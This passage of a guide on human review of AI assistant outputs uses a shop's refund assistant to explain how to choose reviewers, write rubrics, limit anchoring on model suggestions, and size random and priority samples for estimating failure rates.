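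Husain and Shankar's advice to use one reviewer works best for a small company with one product and one kind of user, especially while it is still discovering failures and writing its rubric. It also works well for judging compliance with a written policy, because someone in the company has the authority to say what the policy means. A panel is better for judging preferences, because one person's taste can't represent the range of users' tastes, and for professional judgments where a mistake could seriously hurt someone. Husain and Shankar accept that companies working across several domains or cultures may need more than one reviewer.

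A company can use different reviewers for different judgments. At the shop, the returns specialist could have the final say on refund decisions, while three people with different backgrounds judge tone. A second person should still label some of the specialist's conversations without seeing her labels.

### Language and background

Conversations in another language are the clearest reason to add a reviewer. Suppose 600 of the shop's 5,000 weekly conversations are in Spanish. The specialist could read them in machine translation and check the refund decisions fairly well, but a translation can make a curt reply sound polite or a polite one sound curt. Husain and Shankar recommend a reviewer who knows the users' language and culture, and they would have that person set the standard for those conversations.

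Fluency can matter even when everyone reads the text in its original language. Beck describes an experiment with US residents in which people whose first language was not English labeled significantly fewer tweets as hateful than native speakers did. Another team found that models trained to detect personal attacks in Wikipedia comments were more sensitive when trained on native speakers' labels. Such differences are easy to overlook when hiring reviewers online. Of the people who labeled one collection of English-language tweets for hate speech, 48% lived in Venezuela.

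The evidence on other traits is mixed. One study found no meaningful difference between men's and women's labels across four language tasks, while others found clear differences on toxic language. Politics seems to matter for some subjects. In research that Beck cites, conservative reviewers were more likely to mark African American English as toxic and less likely to mark racist posts as toxic. Most of these studies concern hate speech or offensive language, where the label depends heavily on what the reader finds offensive. There is much less reason to expect politics to affect a judgment such as whether a refund was late.

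This is a reason for the shop to select reviewers directly for their language skills and to recruit a varied group to judge tone and fairness. Demographic traits are poor substitutes for testing what a reviewer can do. Even a varied group may not represent all users. The workers in PrivacyAlign lived in more than 20 countries, but all were fluent in English, and Tamber and colleagues warn that they don't represent users worldwide.

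Attitudes can affect accuracy too. In one of Beck's experiments, people who were more skeptical of AI made fewer mistakes when checking labels they believed an AI system had produced. Someone who is enthusiastic about the shop's new assistant may therefore not be the best person to review its outputs.

### Which refund judgments need a specialist

To define the knowledge a reviewer needs, the shop should go through its criteria one at a time. The answers are more varied than a job title would suggest:

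| Question | Who should judge it |
|---|---|
| Did the payment system issue the right amount? | Nobody, since code can check it |
| Did the assistant confirm the customer's identity before discussing the order? | Any trained reviewer who can see the full trace |
| Did it ask the same question twice? | Any careful reader |
| Was it right to refuse a refund for a kettle that cracked after 40 days? | The policy specialist |
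| Does the photograph show a fault in the glass or damage from a fall? | Someone who has handled many returned kettles, who may not be the policy specialist |
| Was the refusal clear to a customer who doesn't know the policy? | Customers, or people like them |
| Was a reply in Spanish polite? | A reviewer who knows the language and culture |

Sometimes specialists are needed to write criteria but not to apply them. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for judging how chatbots respond to users with symptoms of psychosis. The raters who applied the criteria reached substantial agreement. They apparently weren't specialists, since the paper lists employing domain experts as raters among its plans for future work. Their agreement shows that the criteria were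 usable, but a psychiatrist might have labelled the responses differently.

Specialists shouldn't write all the criteria, either. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compared the criteria that domain experts, lay users and language models proposed for the same tasks. The experts drew on their knowledge of the field, while the lay users focused on what they needed to know and how they wanted it presented. The models' suggestions were often generic. At the shop, the specialist's criterion might be that the assistant applies the correct exception, and a customer's might be that it says when the money will arrive.

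The shop can use this division to save the specialist's time. Suppose she and a general support employee are the two reviewers, and each has time for 60 conversations a week. Code can flag claims of damage and orders older than 30 days. If it flags 40 of the week's random sample of 120, the specialist reads those 40 plus 20 chosen at random from the other 80, and her colleague reads the remaining 60. If the specialist keeps finding more policy errors in her random 20 than her colleague finds in the 60, the colleague is probably missing some. This comparison takes no extra reading time, but with numbers this small it will take months to become informative.

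### Testing and hiring

Once the shop knows what a reviewer must be able to judge, it can build a qualification test from conversations whose final labels people have already settled. The test should show candidates everything a working reviewer would see, including the order record.

The mix of conversations in the test affects how it ranks candidates. If 5% are failures, as in the shop's random sample, a candidate who marks every conversation as good without reading it scores 95%. A candidate as accurate as the lay majority in Chi and colleagues would catch 60% of the failures and correctly pass 86% of the good conversations, but would rank lower, with a score of about 85%. Using equal numbers of failures and good conversations solves this, and so does scoring the two groups separately.

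The test also has to be long enough. If a candidate labels each conversation correctly with probability p, her chance of getting at least m out of n right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k conversations out of n. With 20 conversations and a pass mark of 17, a candidate who is right 90% of the time passes with probability 0.87, and one who is right 70% of the time passes with probability 0.11. With 40 conversations and a pass mark of 33, the probabilities are 0.96 and 0.06. The longer test takes two hours and 40 minutes at the shop's usual four minutes each.

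The shop could also require candidates to catch at least 15 of the 20 failures. Someone who catches 60% on average would pass only about one time in eight. But the shop needs more than three weeks of ordinary reviewing to collect 20 failures, at a rate of six in every 120 conversations.

If the returns specialist alone decided the correct labels for a qualification test, the shop will select people who share her reading of the policy, including any mistakes in it. The shop can limit this by scoring only the cases that two people decided independently, and by asking candidates to explain their answers on a few disputed ones. A candidate who gives a good reason for an unexpected label may be worth hiring.

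Candidates who pass should do a paid trial under working conditions, perhaps reviewing real conversations for four hours in one week. The shop can see whether their notes cite the right policy clause and whether they admit when evidence is missing. A trial can also expose faults in the task. Before their main study, Tamber and colleagues ran three small ones with five workers each, which led them to simplify the instructions and give each person less to do.

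Professionals also need a trial. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts each labeled 200 answers, including 15 control items that the researchers used to compare the experts. The researchers removed one expert as an outlier. A team should ask an outlier to explain her labels before removing her. Similar checks continue after hiring.

### People with a stake in the result

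Researchers who label their own data risk confirmation bias, the tendency to see what supports their hypothesis, so Cheng and colleagues recommend giving the work to independent assistants. In a company, other interests can also bias reviewers. The engineer who wrote the AI assistant's instructions wants them to work. A manager with a target for refund costs may be too ready to approve refusals. Support employees who fear that the AI assistant will replace them have a reason to fail it, and the firm that sold it to the shop benefits if it passes.

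This complicates Husain and Shankar's advice. They suggest that the final decision-maker could be a product manager, and they count a sense of ownership among the advantages. Ownership probably helps in error analysis, because a person who cares about the product will look harder for faults. But it is a liability when the same person produces the failure rate used to decide whether to launch the product. The shop's engineers and product manager can read as many conversations as they like to find problems, but they shouldn't supply the reference labels or the figures that management uses to judge their work.

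In a small company, everyone who understands the policy may have some stake in the result. The shop can then hide what the reviewer doesn't need to know. Chi and colleagues didn't tell their trained raters which instructions had produced each reply or how the automated judges had labeled it. The shop could mix conversations from the old and new versions of the assistant and remove the version numbers, so that a reviewer who hopes the new one will do better can't easily favor it.

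## What should reviewers be asked, told and shown?

Competent reviewers can disagree if they interpret a question differently or see different evidence. If the engineers ask the shop's returns specialist and her colleague whether the assistant "handled the refund correctly", one may check the amount while the other thinks about how the customer felt.

### Response formats

Four formats are common, and a team can combine them:

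| Format | Example for the refund assistant | What the team learns | Common errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Did the assistant confirm the customer's identity before discussing the order? | How often the assistant meets a standard | Reviewers draw the line in different places; a trivial fault and a serious one get the same label |
| Rating scale | How clear was the explanation, from 1 to 5? | How much quality varies | Reviewers use the numbers differently and retreat to the middle |
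| Pairwise choice | Which of these two replies explains the refusal better? | Which version people prefer | Length and polish sway the choice; both replies may be unacceptable |
| Marking spans of text | Highlight any sentence that misstates the policy | Where the fault is | Reviewers choose different boundaries; an omission leaves nothing to highlight |

Pairwise choices are useful when reviewers can tell which reply is better but would struggle to put a number on it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, had contractors for OpenAI rate four critiques of the same code side by side, because ratings are more consistent within a comparison than across separate ones. They converted the results into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. If A and B have scores R_A and R_B, a reviewer prefers A with probability

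P = 1 / [1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)]

A lead of 100 points means A wins about 64% of the time. The score doesn't show whether either version follows the refund policy. Comparisons also take twice as much reading. The shop could judge 60 pairs a week, and one version would have to win at least 39 of them for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

Marking spans helps engineers find a fault, but reviewers need another way to record what a response leaves out. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes a tool that combines highlighting with a checklist. An expert highlights a passage or writes a note, then turns it into an item that a good response must have, should have or should avoid. A language model then checks whether each response contains that item. Dietz presents a prototype but does not test whether it produces better labels.

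### Pass or fail, or degrees of quality?

On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar recommend pass-or-fail labels for almost all product evaluation. They argue that reviewers can't agree on the difference between a 3 and a 4, and many choose the middle of a scale to avoid a hard decision. With two options, a reviewer has to decide what is unacceptable, and usually decides faster. They also claim that teams need larger samples to detect differences on a scale.

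Pass-or-fail labels discard degrees of quality. An assistant that refunds $2 too much and one that gives a customer's address to a stranger both fail. Husain and Shankar's claim about sample sizes is also doubtful. Suppose that the clarity of replies follows a bell curve and that reviewers score it consistently. If the team fails the lower half, its labels keep only 2/π, or about 64%, of the information about a small change in average clarity, so it needs about 1.6 times as many outputs to detect the change as it would with the scores. If it fails only the worst 5%, it needs about 4.5 times as many. The claim can hold only where reviewers use the scale so inconsistently that the noise outweighs this loss, and Husain and Shankar give no measurements.

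Practitioners also care about some failures more than others. One practitioner quoted in *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) could accept failures on some criteria but said that other criteria "must absolutely pass".

Husain and Shankar would keep binary labels and use more of them. Instead of rating accuracy from 1 to 5, a reviewer could check for each of five expected facts and record that a reply included four. The team can group its checks by severity and report separately on those that should block a release. For a single overall figure, they suggest the share of outputs that pass every check. This figure falls quickly as the team adds checks. If 95% of outputs pass each of five independent checks, only 77% pass all five.

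Most refund criteria suit this approach, because a customer either was or wasn't entitled to the money. Warmth is harder to divide into checks, so a scale or a pairwise choice makes more sense for it.

### Read first, then write the rubric

Shankar and colleagues mainly wanted to know how people develop automated checks they can trust. They recruited nine practitioners experienced in building products on language models. Each thought aloud while using a tool called EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. EvalGen suggests criteria, has the user mark outputs as good or bad, and looks for automated checks that match those marks. The outputs in the standard task came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had picked out well-known people and other entities from 100 tweets and described each entity in a sentence.

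Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading, which the researchers call criteria drift. They wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't foreseen, and they reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Participants also interpreted the rule against hashtags differently. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike", while another wanted it to return "Nike".

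The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but could discover them only by grading. Two graded some outputs before choosing any criteria and found this useful. Another said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

The study followed nine people working briefly on an unfamiliar task, so it can't show how common drift is. The researchers also didn't measure how many early labels would have changed. They doubt that participants would have settled on fixed criteria with more time, because participants were adapting their criteria to whatever the model produced. Shankar also co-wrote the hamel.dev guide, so the guide's advice on drift isn't independent support.

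Still, the finding suggests reading outputs first, then writing the rubric, then relabeling the earlier items. Husain and Shankar add that reviewers who start with a checklist tend to overlook problems that aren't on it. A reviewer might confirm that the assistant passed a refund request to an employee, as the policy requires, but not notice how frustrating the process was for the customer.

If the shop changes a criterion after 90 conversations have been labeled, rereading them all takes six hours. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they relied on for each item, information that most projects don't keep. If only 12 of the 90 labels depend on the changed rule, relabeling takes 48 minutes. A new criterion still requires rereading all 90, because nobody was looking for that fault before.

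Drift can also lower a standard. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule moved it closer to what the model was already doing. If the shop's reviewers did the same with the returns policy, the policy would gradually come to match whatever the assistant already does. Whoever is responsible for the policy should approve any change to what it requires, and the team should freeze the rubric before measuring a failure rate.

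### One standard or the reviewer's own view

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive instructions, which impose one standard on every reviewer, from descriptive instructions, which invite each reviewer's own view. To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, is a version of kappa for more than two reviewers.

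| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition made no measurable difference. The people who received it disagreed about much the same posts as those giving a personal opinion, so they probably relied on their own views. A team that adds a one-line definition to its question shouldn't assume that its reviewers share a standard. The high agreement in the last row shows that people applied the guidelines in the same way, but not that the guidelines were right.

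Prescriptive instructions therefore suit policy compliance, and descriptive ones suit preferences. Both have practical drawbacks. Detailed guidelines can become very long, like the 300 pages that Facebook's moderators used in 2021. Representing a range of opinions takes many people, and Röttger and colleagues cite a study that collected labels from 641 people on only 15 examples. They warn most strongly against leaving the choice between the two approaches open, because the resulting labels neither apply one standard nor represent a range of views.

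The shop's engineers could ask a prescriptive question, such as "Does the policy entitle this customer to a refund?", or a descriptive one, such as "Would you have been satisfied with this reply?" If they ask "Did the assistant respond appropriately?", the reviewer has to guess which of the two they want answered.

### Rewriting a vague criterion

The criterion "handled the refund correctly" has the same problem. Suppose the shop's two reviewers use it to label two conversations.

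In one conversation, a customer asks to return a $40 lamp 12 days after buying it. The assistant asks for her order number, confirms her identity, asks for the order number again and refunds $40. The specialist passes the conversation because the customer received the right amount, but her colleague fails it because the customer had to repeat herself.

In the other conversation, a customer asks on day 29 to return an unworn jacket. The assistant requests a photograph, which she sends on day 31. The assistant then refuses the return because the 30-day return period has ended. The specialist passes this conversation too, but her colleague fails it because the customer asked in time.

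The reviewers disagree about the lamp because the criterion covers both the decision and the service. The engineers can separate them:

- **Refund decision:** The assistant makes the decision that the returns policy requires, and the payment record matches it.
- **Repeated question:** The assistant does not ask for information that the customer has already given.

Both reviewers can now pass the lamp conversation on the refund decision and fail it on the repeated question. They still can't agree about the jacket, because the policy doesn't state whether the customer must only ask within 30 days or also supply everything the shop needs. The engineers can't settle that by improving the wording. They ask the manager who owns the policy, and she decides that the date of the first request counts. The refund criterion becomes:

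> Count the days from purchase to the customer's first request for a refund. If there are 30 or fewer, the assistant must refund the price paid. If there are more, it must refuse, unless a listed exception applies. Pass the conversation if the decision and the payment record both follow this rule. Fail it if either does not. Choose "cannot decide" if the purchase date or payment record is missing, or if the policy does not cover the case.

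With this version, the reviewers can decide both conversations:

| Conversation | Refund decision | Repeated question |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Pass | Fail |
| Jacket | Fail | Pass |

The engineers wrote the criterion with these two conversations in mind, so both reviewers should try it on perhaps 20 new ones. The lamp and jacket conversations can go into the rubric as examples. The reviewers must also relabel any earlier refusals where the customer first asked within 30 days. The criterion is now specific enough that code could check most of it, and the reviewer would only have to identify the first request and any exception.

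### What to hide from reviewers

Chi and colleagues hid the origin of each reply from their trained raters. Dietz also recommends keeping outputs anonymous, and showing them in random order. She didn't test this, but McAleese and colleagues found some evidence of favoritism. In part of their study, contractors rated a set of critiques that included one based on their own notes, and they typically rated that one higher than independent reviewers did.

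The shop should hide version numbers, any existing labels and the customer's satisfaction score from reviewers. Reviewers may still recognize the new version by its writing style. The engineers can check this by having reviewers label a few conversations and then guess which version produced each one.

Random order also protects a comparison from drift in a reviewer's standards. If she reads 60 conversations from the old version and then 60 from the new one, a change in her strictness will look like a change in the assistant.

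Whether the first outputs a reviewer sees are right or wrong may matter less. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 crowd workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Seeing three correct figures first, rather than three wrong ones, made no meaningful difference to how workers judged the next seven. Workers did spend longer on the first three, averaging 71 seconds on each, compared with 48 seconds on each of the others. Showing outputs in random order at least prevents one version of the assistant from getting all the extra attention.

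### Missing evidence and unequal effort

Husain and Shankar like binary labels because a scale lets reviewers hide their uncertainty by choosing the middle. A "cannot decide" option could also let reviewers avoid hard judgments. But without it, a reviewer who can't see the payment record has to guess, and nobody can later tell her guesses from her judgments. The shop could offer the option but require a reason, such as missing evidence or an unclear rule. Reviewers may not use it much. The contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study could decline examples but declined only 4%, mostly because the examples were broken or not in English.

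The team also has to decide how to count these answers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, scored "Can't confidently assess" as incorrect. That is reasonable for measuring how often reviewers reach a known answer. To measure the assistant, it is better to report a range. If the shop's reviewers fail six of 120 conversations and can't decide on another six, the failure rate in the sample is between 5% and 10%.

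Reviewers will be able to decide many cases they would otherwise leave undecided if the evidence is on the same screen. Husain and Shankar advise showing an email formatted as an email, and putting the outcome, such as a confirmation or a changed database record, beside the conversation. They also suggest collapsing less important details, which the reviewer can open when needed. For refunds, the order date, the policy clause and the payment record should stay visible, because a reviewer with four minutes may not open a collapsed panel.

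People don't always apply a rule they've been shown. The workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment had the rules for a valid figure at the bottom of every screen. They caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of the errors they had to understand the rules to spot. The shop might do better to make reviewers enter the purchase date and the request date before choosing a label.

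Such extra work should be the same whichever label the reviewer chooses. When Beck and colleagues required workers to type the correct value after rejecting a figure, the workers rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% without the requirement, and the difference disappeared in the researchers' regression. The requirement changed the kind of mistake workers made without making them less accurate, although the paper's abstract stresses the missed errors. If the shop requires a written note only for failures, its reviewers will probably record fewer failures.

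### Long traces

An agent that works for hours can leave a trace that nobody has time to read closely. Husain and Shankar suggest that reviewers concentrate on the first upstream failure, the earliest mistake that could have caused later ones. If the refund assistant opens the wrong order, it may then quote the wrong price, refund the wrong amount and email the wrong customer. Recording each of these later errors takes time and adds little information.

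Reviewers who stop at the first failure undercount later ones. Suppose the assistant opens the wrong order in 30% of long traces and, independently, forgets to send a confirmation in 20%. Reviewers will record the missing confirmation in only 14% of traces (0.7 × 0.2). Once the engineers fix the first problem, the recorded rate will rise to 20%, even though the assistant sends confirmations as often as before. Husain and Shankar don't estimate the size of this undercount, but they suggest recording every independent failure when feasible. The rule also works badly when the assistant recovers from a mistake, for example by noticing that it opened the wrong order and correcting itself before any harm is done.

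The rule therefore suits error analysis better than measurement. For a failure rate or a reference label, the reviewer has to check the relevant criterion through the whole trace, even after finding another fault. Otherwise, engineers testing a judge that detects missing confirmations would treat some real failures as passes. If the trace is too long for that, Husain and Shankar suggest building a tool that extracts the relevant evidence with links to where it appears in the trace, and having a domain expert validate the extraction.

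### Showing reviewers a model's suggestion

A language model can also suggest the label itself, which sometimes saves time. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) describes a small test in which two annotators checked a model's labels for the sentiment and emotions in 40 pieces of text. Without the model's labels, the work took about 50% longer and agreement fell slightly, so the researchers kept the suggestions for the remaining 160 pieces. But two people who see the same suggestions may agree simply because both accept them.

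A much larger experiment found no gain in speed. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowd workers tag excerpts from community conversations, with about five people for each excerpt. In the main experiment, which used 200 excerpts from New York about health and vaccination, workers without suggestions took an average of 54 seconds. Those who saw GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. They felt more confident in their answers, and they accepted most of what GPT-4 proposed:

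| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's tags that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's tags that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The F1 score combines the share of the model's tags that are correct with the share of correct tags that it finds. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4's tags were the same in both columns, so its score rose only because people's labels had moved towards them. The ranges cover three ways of displaying the suggestions, one of which disclosed that they came from AI, so disclosure did little to prevent anchoring.

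The task was subjective and had no independent answer key, so some suggestions may have improved the labels. Schroeder and colleagues note that domain experts might be less easily influenced than crowd workers. But a team that tests a model against labels that model influenced will probably overestimate its performance.

Written criticism can help reviewers find faults they would have missed. McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4 to criticize code and gave its comments to contractors as a first draft. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example when writing critiques. With the model's help, they wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone. These critiques also contained more nitpicks and invented bugs than those people wrote alone, but fewer than those the model wrote alone.

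The researchers also ran the model on answers that one reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, another reviewer read the answer with the criticism, and in 24% of these cases the criticism led to a substantially lower rating. Without criticism, second reviewers rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the effect of showing the criticism, because the 24% covers only answers in which the model had reported a problem. Some reviewers may also have accepted incorrect criticism. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may find more real faults but also make false ones sound more convincing.

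Jain and colleagues were better able to separate help from anchoring because they had reference labels. People checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. Their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, and an AI fact-checker was right 87.7%. However, on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Using human labels for those 280 sentences and the fact-checker's labels for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

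The researchers then varied the help that people received. Those who saw the fact-checker's label, explanation and confidence relied on it too much. On the low-confidence sentences, people who saw only its search results and selected quotations benefited when the fact-checker was right and weren't misled when it was wrong, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. As people gained practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the forms of help that most strongly suggested an answer made people less accurate. A team that adopts such help should therefore test it again once its reviewers are experienced.

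Another safeguard is to have reviewers record their own label before they see a suggestion. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project to identify characteristics of speakers from text, used this procedure. The model still identified clues that people had overlooked, such as a remark in Italian that something "doesn't look vegetarian", which was a sign that the speaker was vegetarian. The paper doesn't report a comparison with other procedures, but Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making an initial decision reduced over-reliance. Husain and Shankar similarly advise people to annotate at least 30 traces before an AI agent suggests any failures.

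The shop could record the reviewer's first label, then show her the judge's label and store any revision separately. Engineers would test the judge against the first labels and use the revisions to look for faults that reviewers had missed. This would save little or no time, because the reviewer finishes her own reading before she gets any help.

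## Which outputs should be reviewed, and by how many people?

The shop's reviewers can read 120 of the week's 5,000 conversations. How they pick those 120 determines which questions they can answer from their labels, and careful reading can't make up for a badly chosen sample.

### Random, stratified and priority samples

A random sample gives every conversation the same chance of selection. For a stratified sample, the team divides the conversations into groups, such as by language, and draws at random within each group. In priority sampling, the team picks the conversations most likely to contain a failure, or those where a failure would do most harm.

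| Sample | Question it answers | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | How often does the assistant fail overall? | 120 of all 5,000 conversations | Only about 14 will be in Spanish, and rare failures may not appear |
| Stratified | How often does it fail in each group? | 60 of the 600 Spanish conversations and 60 of the 4,400 others | The overall rate needs weighting |
| Priority | What do failures look like, and where are there more? | Every large refund and every complaint | The other conversations go unread |

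On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar describe several ways to find traces worth reviewing. A team can group traces by content and read a few from each group, look at extremes such as very slow replies, have a classifier flag likely failures, or follow up on negative feedback. Each method misses some failures. A classifier, for example, mostly finds the kinds its makers already knew about. They therefore advise including some randomly chosen traces in every batch.

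A failure rate from a priority sample is not the overall rate. Suppose code flags 500 conversations because the customer complained or the refund was large. The reviewers read 60 of these and find 12 failures, then read 60 of the other 4,500 and find two. That makes 14 failures in 120 conversations, or 11.7%. But each flagged conversation they read represents 500/60, or about eight, and each unflagged one represents 4,500/60, or 75. The estimated number of failures for the week is

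12 × (500/60) + 2 × (4,500/60) = 100 + 150 = 250

which is 5% of 5,000. In general, the team divides each label by the probability that it would select that conversation. This works only if it knows the probabilities and none of them is zero. If the reviewers had read only flagged conversations, no weighting could have recovered the 150 failures elsewhere.

The weighted estimate has a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points, slightly wider than the 3.9 points of a plain random sample, because it depends heavily on the two unflagged failures. A third unflagged failure would have raised the estimate to 6.5%. But the reviewers have 14 failures to study, instead of the about six that a random sample would have given them.

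*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) works out the best way to choose outputs for human review when a team has an automated judge's score for every output and uses human labels to correct those scores. The chance of sending an output to a person should rise in proportion to the judge's typical error on outputs of that kind, and the team should always send those where the judge is least reliable. This helps most when some outputs are much harder to judge than others. The rule is hard to apply at first, because a team starting out doesn't yet know where its judge makes errors.

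### When the queue picks the sample

If a team doesn't choose a sampling method, the order of its review queue determines which conversations get reviewed. Suppose the shop's review tool lists the newest conversations first, and both reviewers work through the list every Tuesday morning. If the shop averages 30 conversations an hour, the top 120 go back only four hours. The reviewers will never see a conversation from the weekend, when there may be no employee to take over a difficult case.

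Listing the oldest first is no better. After ten weeks, the reviewers will have read 1,200 conversations, all from the first two days. If the tool lists conversations with complaints or low judge scores first, the shop is doing priority sampling without recording the probabilities, so it can't reweight the results.

When reviewers can't reach the end of the queue, the simplest remedy is to give every conversation a random number and sort by it. What they have read when they stop will then be a random sample, as long as they don't skip conversations or stop because of what they have just read. A shop that also wants to review complaints can put them in a second queue and record which queue each label came from.

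Queue order also affects how many people review each output. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models support second-language teaching, set a target of at least three raters per item, but only 60% of items reached it. The paper recommends releasing items in batches, each only after the previous one has enough ratings. If the raters then run out of time, some of the items will still have complete labels. Items should be assigned to batches at random, or the last topics in the list will have no labels.

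### What 120 random conversations can show

If six of 120 random conversations are failures, or 5%, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n] = 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/120) = 0.039

or nearly four points either way. Even this is somewhat optimistic. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that error bars based on the central limit theorem, as this one is, usually understate the uncertainty when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. The Wilson interval, which copes better with small counts, runs from 2.3% to 10.5%.

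One week's sample therefore can't reveal a rise from 5% to 7%, even though that would mean 100 more bad conversations a week. The sample would contain 8.4 failures on average instead of six, and about a quarter of the time it would contain six or fewer. By the same calculation used to compare two versions of the assistant, reviewers would need about 2,200 conversations from before the rise and 2,200 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Each set would take more than 18 weeks to read.

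A weekly sample can still detect large changes. Suppose the shop investigates whenever it finds 12 or more failures. If the failure rate stayed at 5%, this would cause about one false alarm a year. If the rate jumped to 15%, the shop would notice in the first week 96% of the time. If it rose to 7%, the shop would find 12 or more failures in only about one week in seven.

The shop can combine four weeks of samples to bring the margin down to about two points, as long as nobody changed the assistant during that time. Reading more of one week's conversations can't remove the margin entirely, because that week's customers are a sample of all the people who might have written to the shop. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions the same way, as a sample from a larger, unseen population. Even if the reviewers read all 5,000 conversations, they would know the assistant's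 underlying failure rate only to within about 0.6 points.

### Rare failures

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. If a failure occurs in 1% of conversations, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no examples of it. For a sample of 300, the chance is about 5%.

The same calculation shows what a team can conclude when it finds nothing. It looks for the highest failure rate p that would still produce n clean reviews 5% of the time:

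(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p is approximately 3/n. If the shop's reviewers find no privacy breaches in 120 random conversations, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 2.5%, or 125 breaches a week.

If the assistant reveals another customer's address in one conversation in 1,000, or five a week, the reviewers have an 11% chance of seeing a case in a given week. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 1,000, they would need to review 3,000 conversations without finding a case, which would take 25 weeks.

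For rare failures, Husain and Shankar recommend searching for signals that tend to accompany them, such as repeated attempts or a particular sequence of tool calls. The shop could use code to find any reply containing an address that isn't on the customer's account. If the code flags 20 conversations, the reviewers might confirm five breaches, then spend the rest of their time on 100 random conversations from the other 4,980 and find no more. By the 3/n rule, the search could still have missed about 150 breaches. The search gives the engineers examples to fix, and the random sample sets a loose upper limit on the number of breaches that remain.

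### More conversations or more reviewers?

The shop's 120 reviews could cover 120 conversations once each, or 60 conversations twice. Let N be the number of conversations and K the number of reviewers who read each one. If conversations are a random sample and reviewers' errors are independent, the variance of the average label is

σ_b²/N + σ_e²/(NK)

where σ_b² is the variance between conversations, since some are worse than others, and σ_e² is the noise that comes from who happens to review them. The total number of reviews, B, is N times K. Replacing N with B/K gives

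(Kσ_b² + σ_e²)/B

With a fixed budget of B reviews, the variance of the estimated average can only grow as K, the number of reviews per conversation, grows. One review per conversation is therefore best for estimating an average, because extra reviewers reduce only the reviewer noise, while extra conversations also reduce the variance from sampling conversations.

Suppose five in six reviewers would fail each of a certain 6% of conversations, and nobody would fail the rest. The average failure rate is again 5%, σ_b² is 0.0392 and σ_e² is 0.0083.

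| Reviewers per conversation | Conversations | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 3.9 points |
| 2 | 60 | 5.3 points |
| 3 | 40 | 6.3 points |

Calculations of this kind come from psychometrics, where researchers use them to decide how many raters, items and occasions fit a study's budget, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains. The calculation here assumes that conversations are free. If outputs are expensive to produce, as with an agent that runs for hours, a second review can be worthwhile. With the variances above, this requires an output to cost more than nine times as much as a review.

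A similar result holds for comparing two binary classifiers, such as automated judges that pass or fail conversations. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label on each of many items identifies the better classifier more reliably than taking a majority vote on fewer items. They also checked more than four billion combinations of settings numerically and found no exception at smaller budgets.

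If each label is correct with probability q, taking the majority of three multiplies the average difference between the classifiers by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5 and is 1.32 when reviewers are right 80% of the time. Labeling three times as many items has the same effect as multiplying that difference by √3, or about 1.73. The theorem assumes that reviewers are more often right than wrong on every item, and it can fail if label errors systematically favor the worse classifier or if unlabeled items are expensive.

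### When the spread of opinion matters

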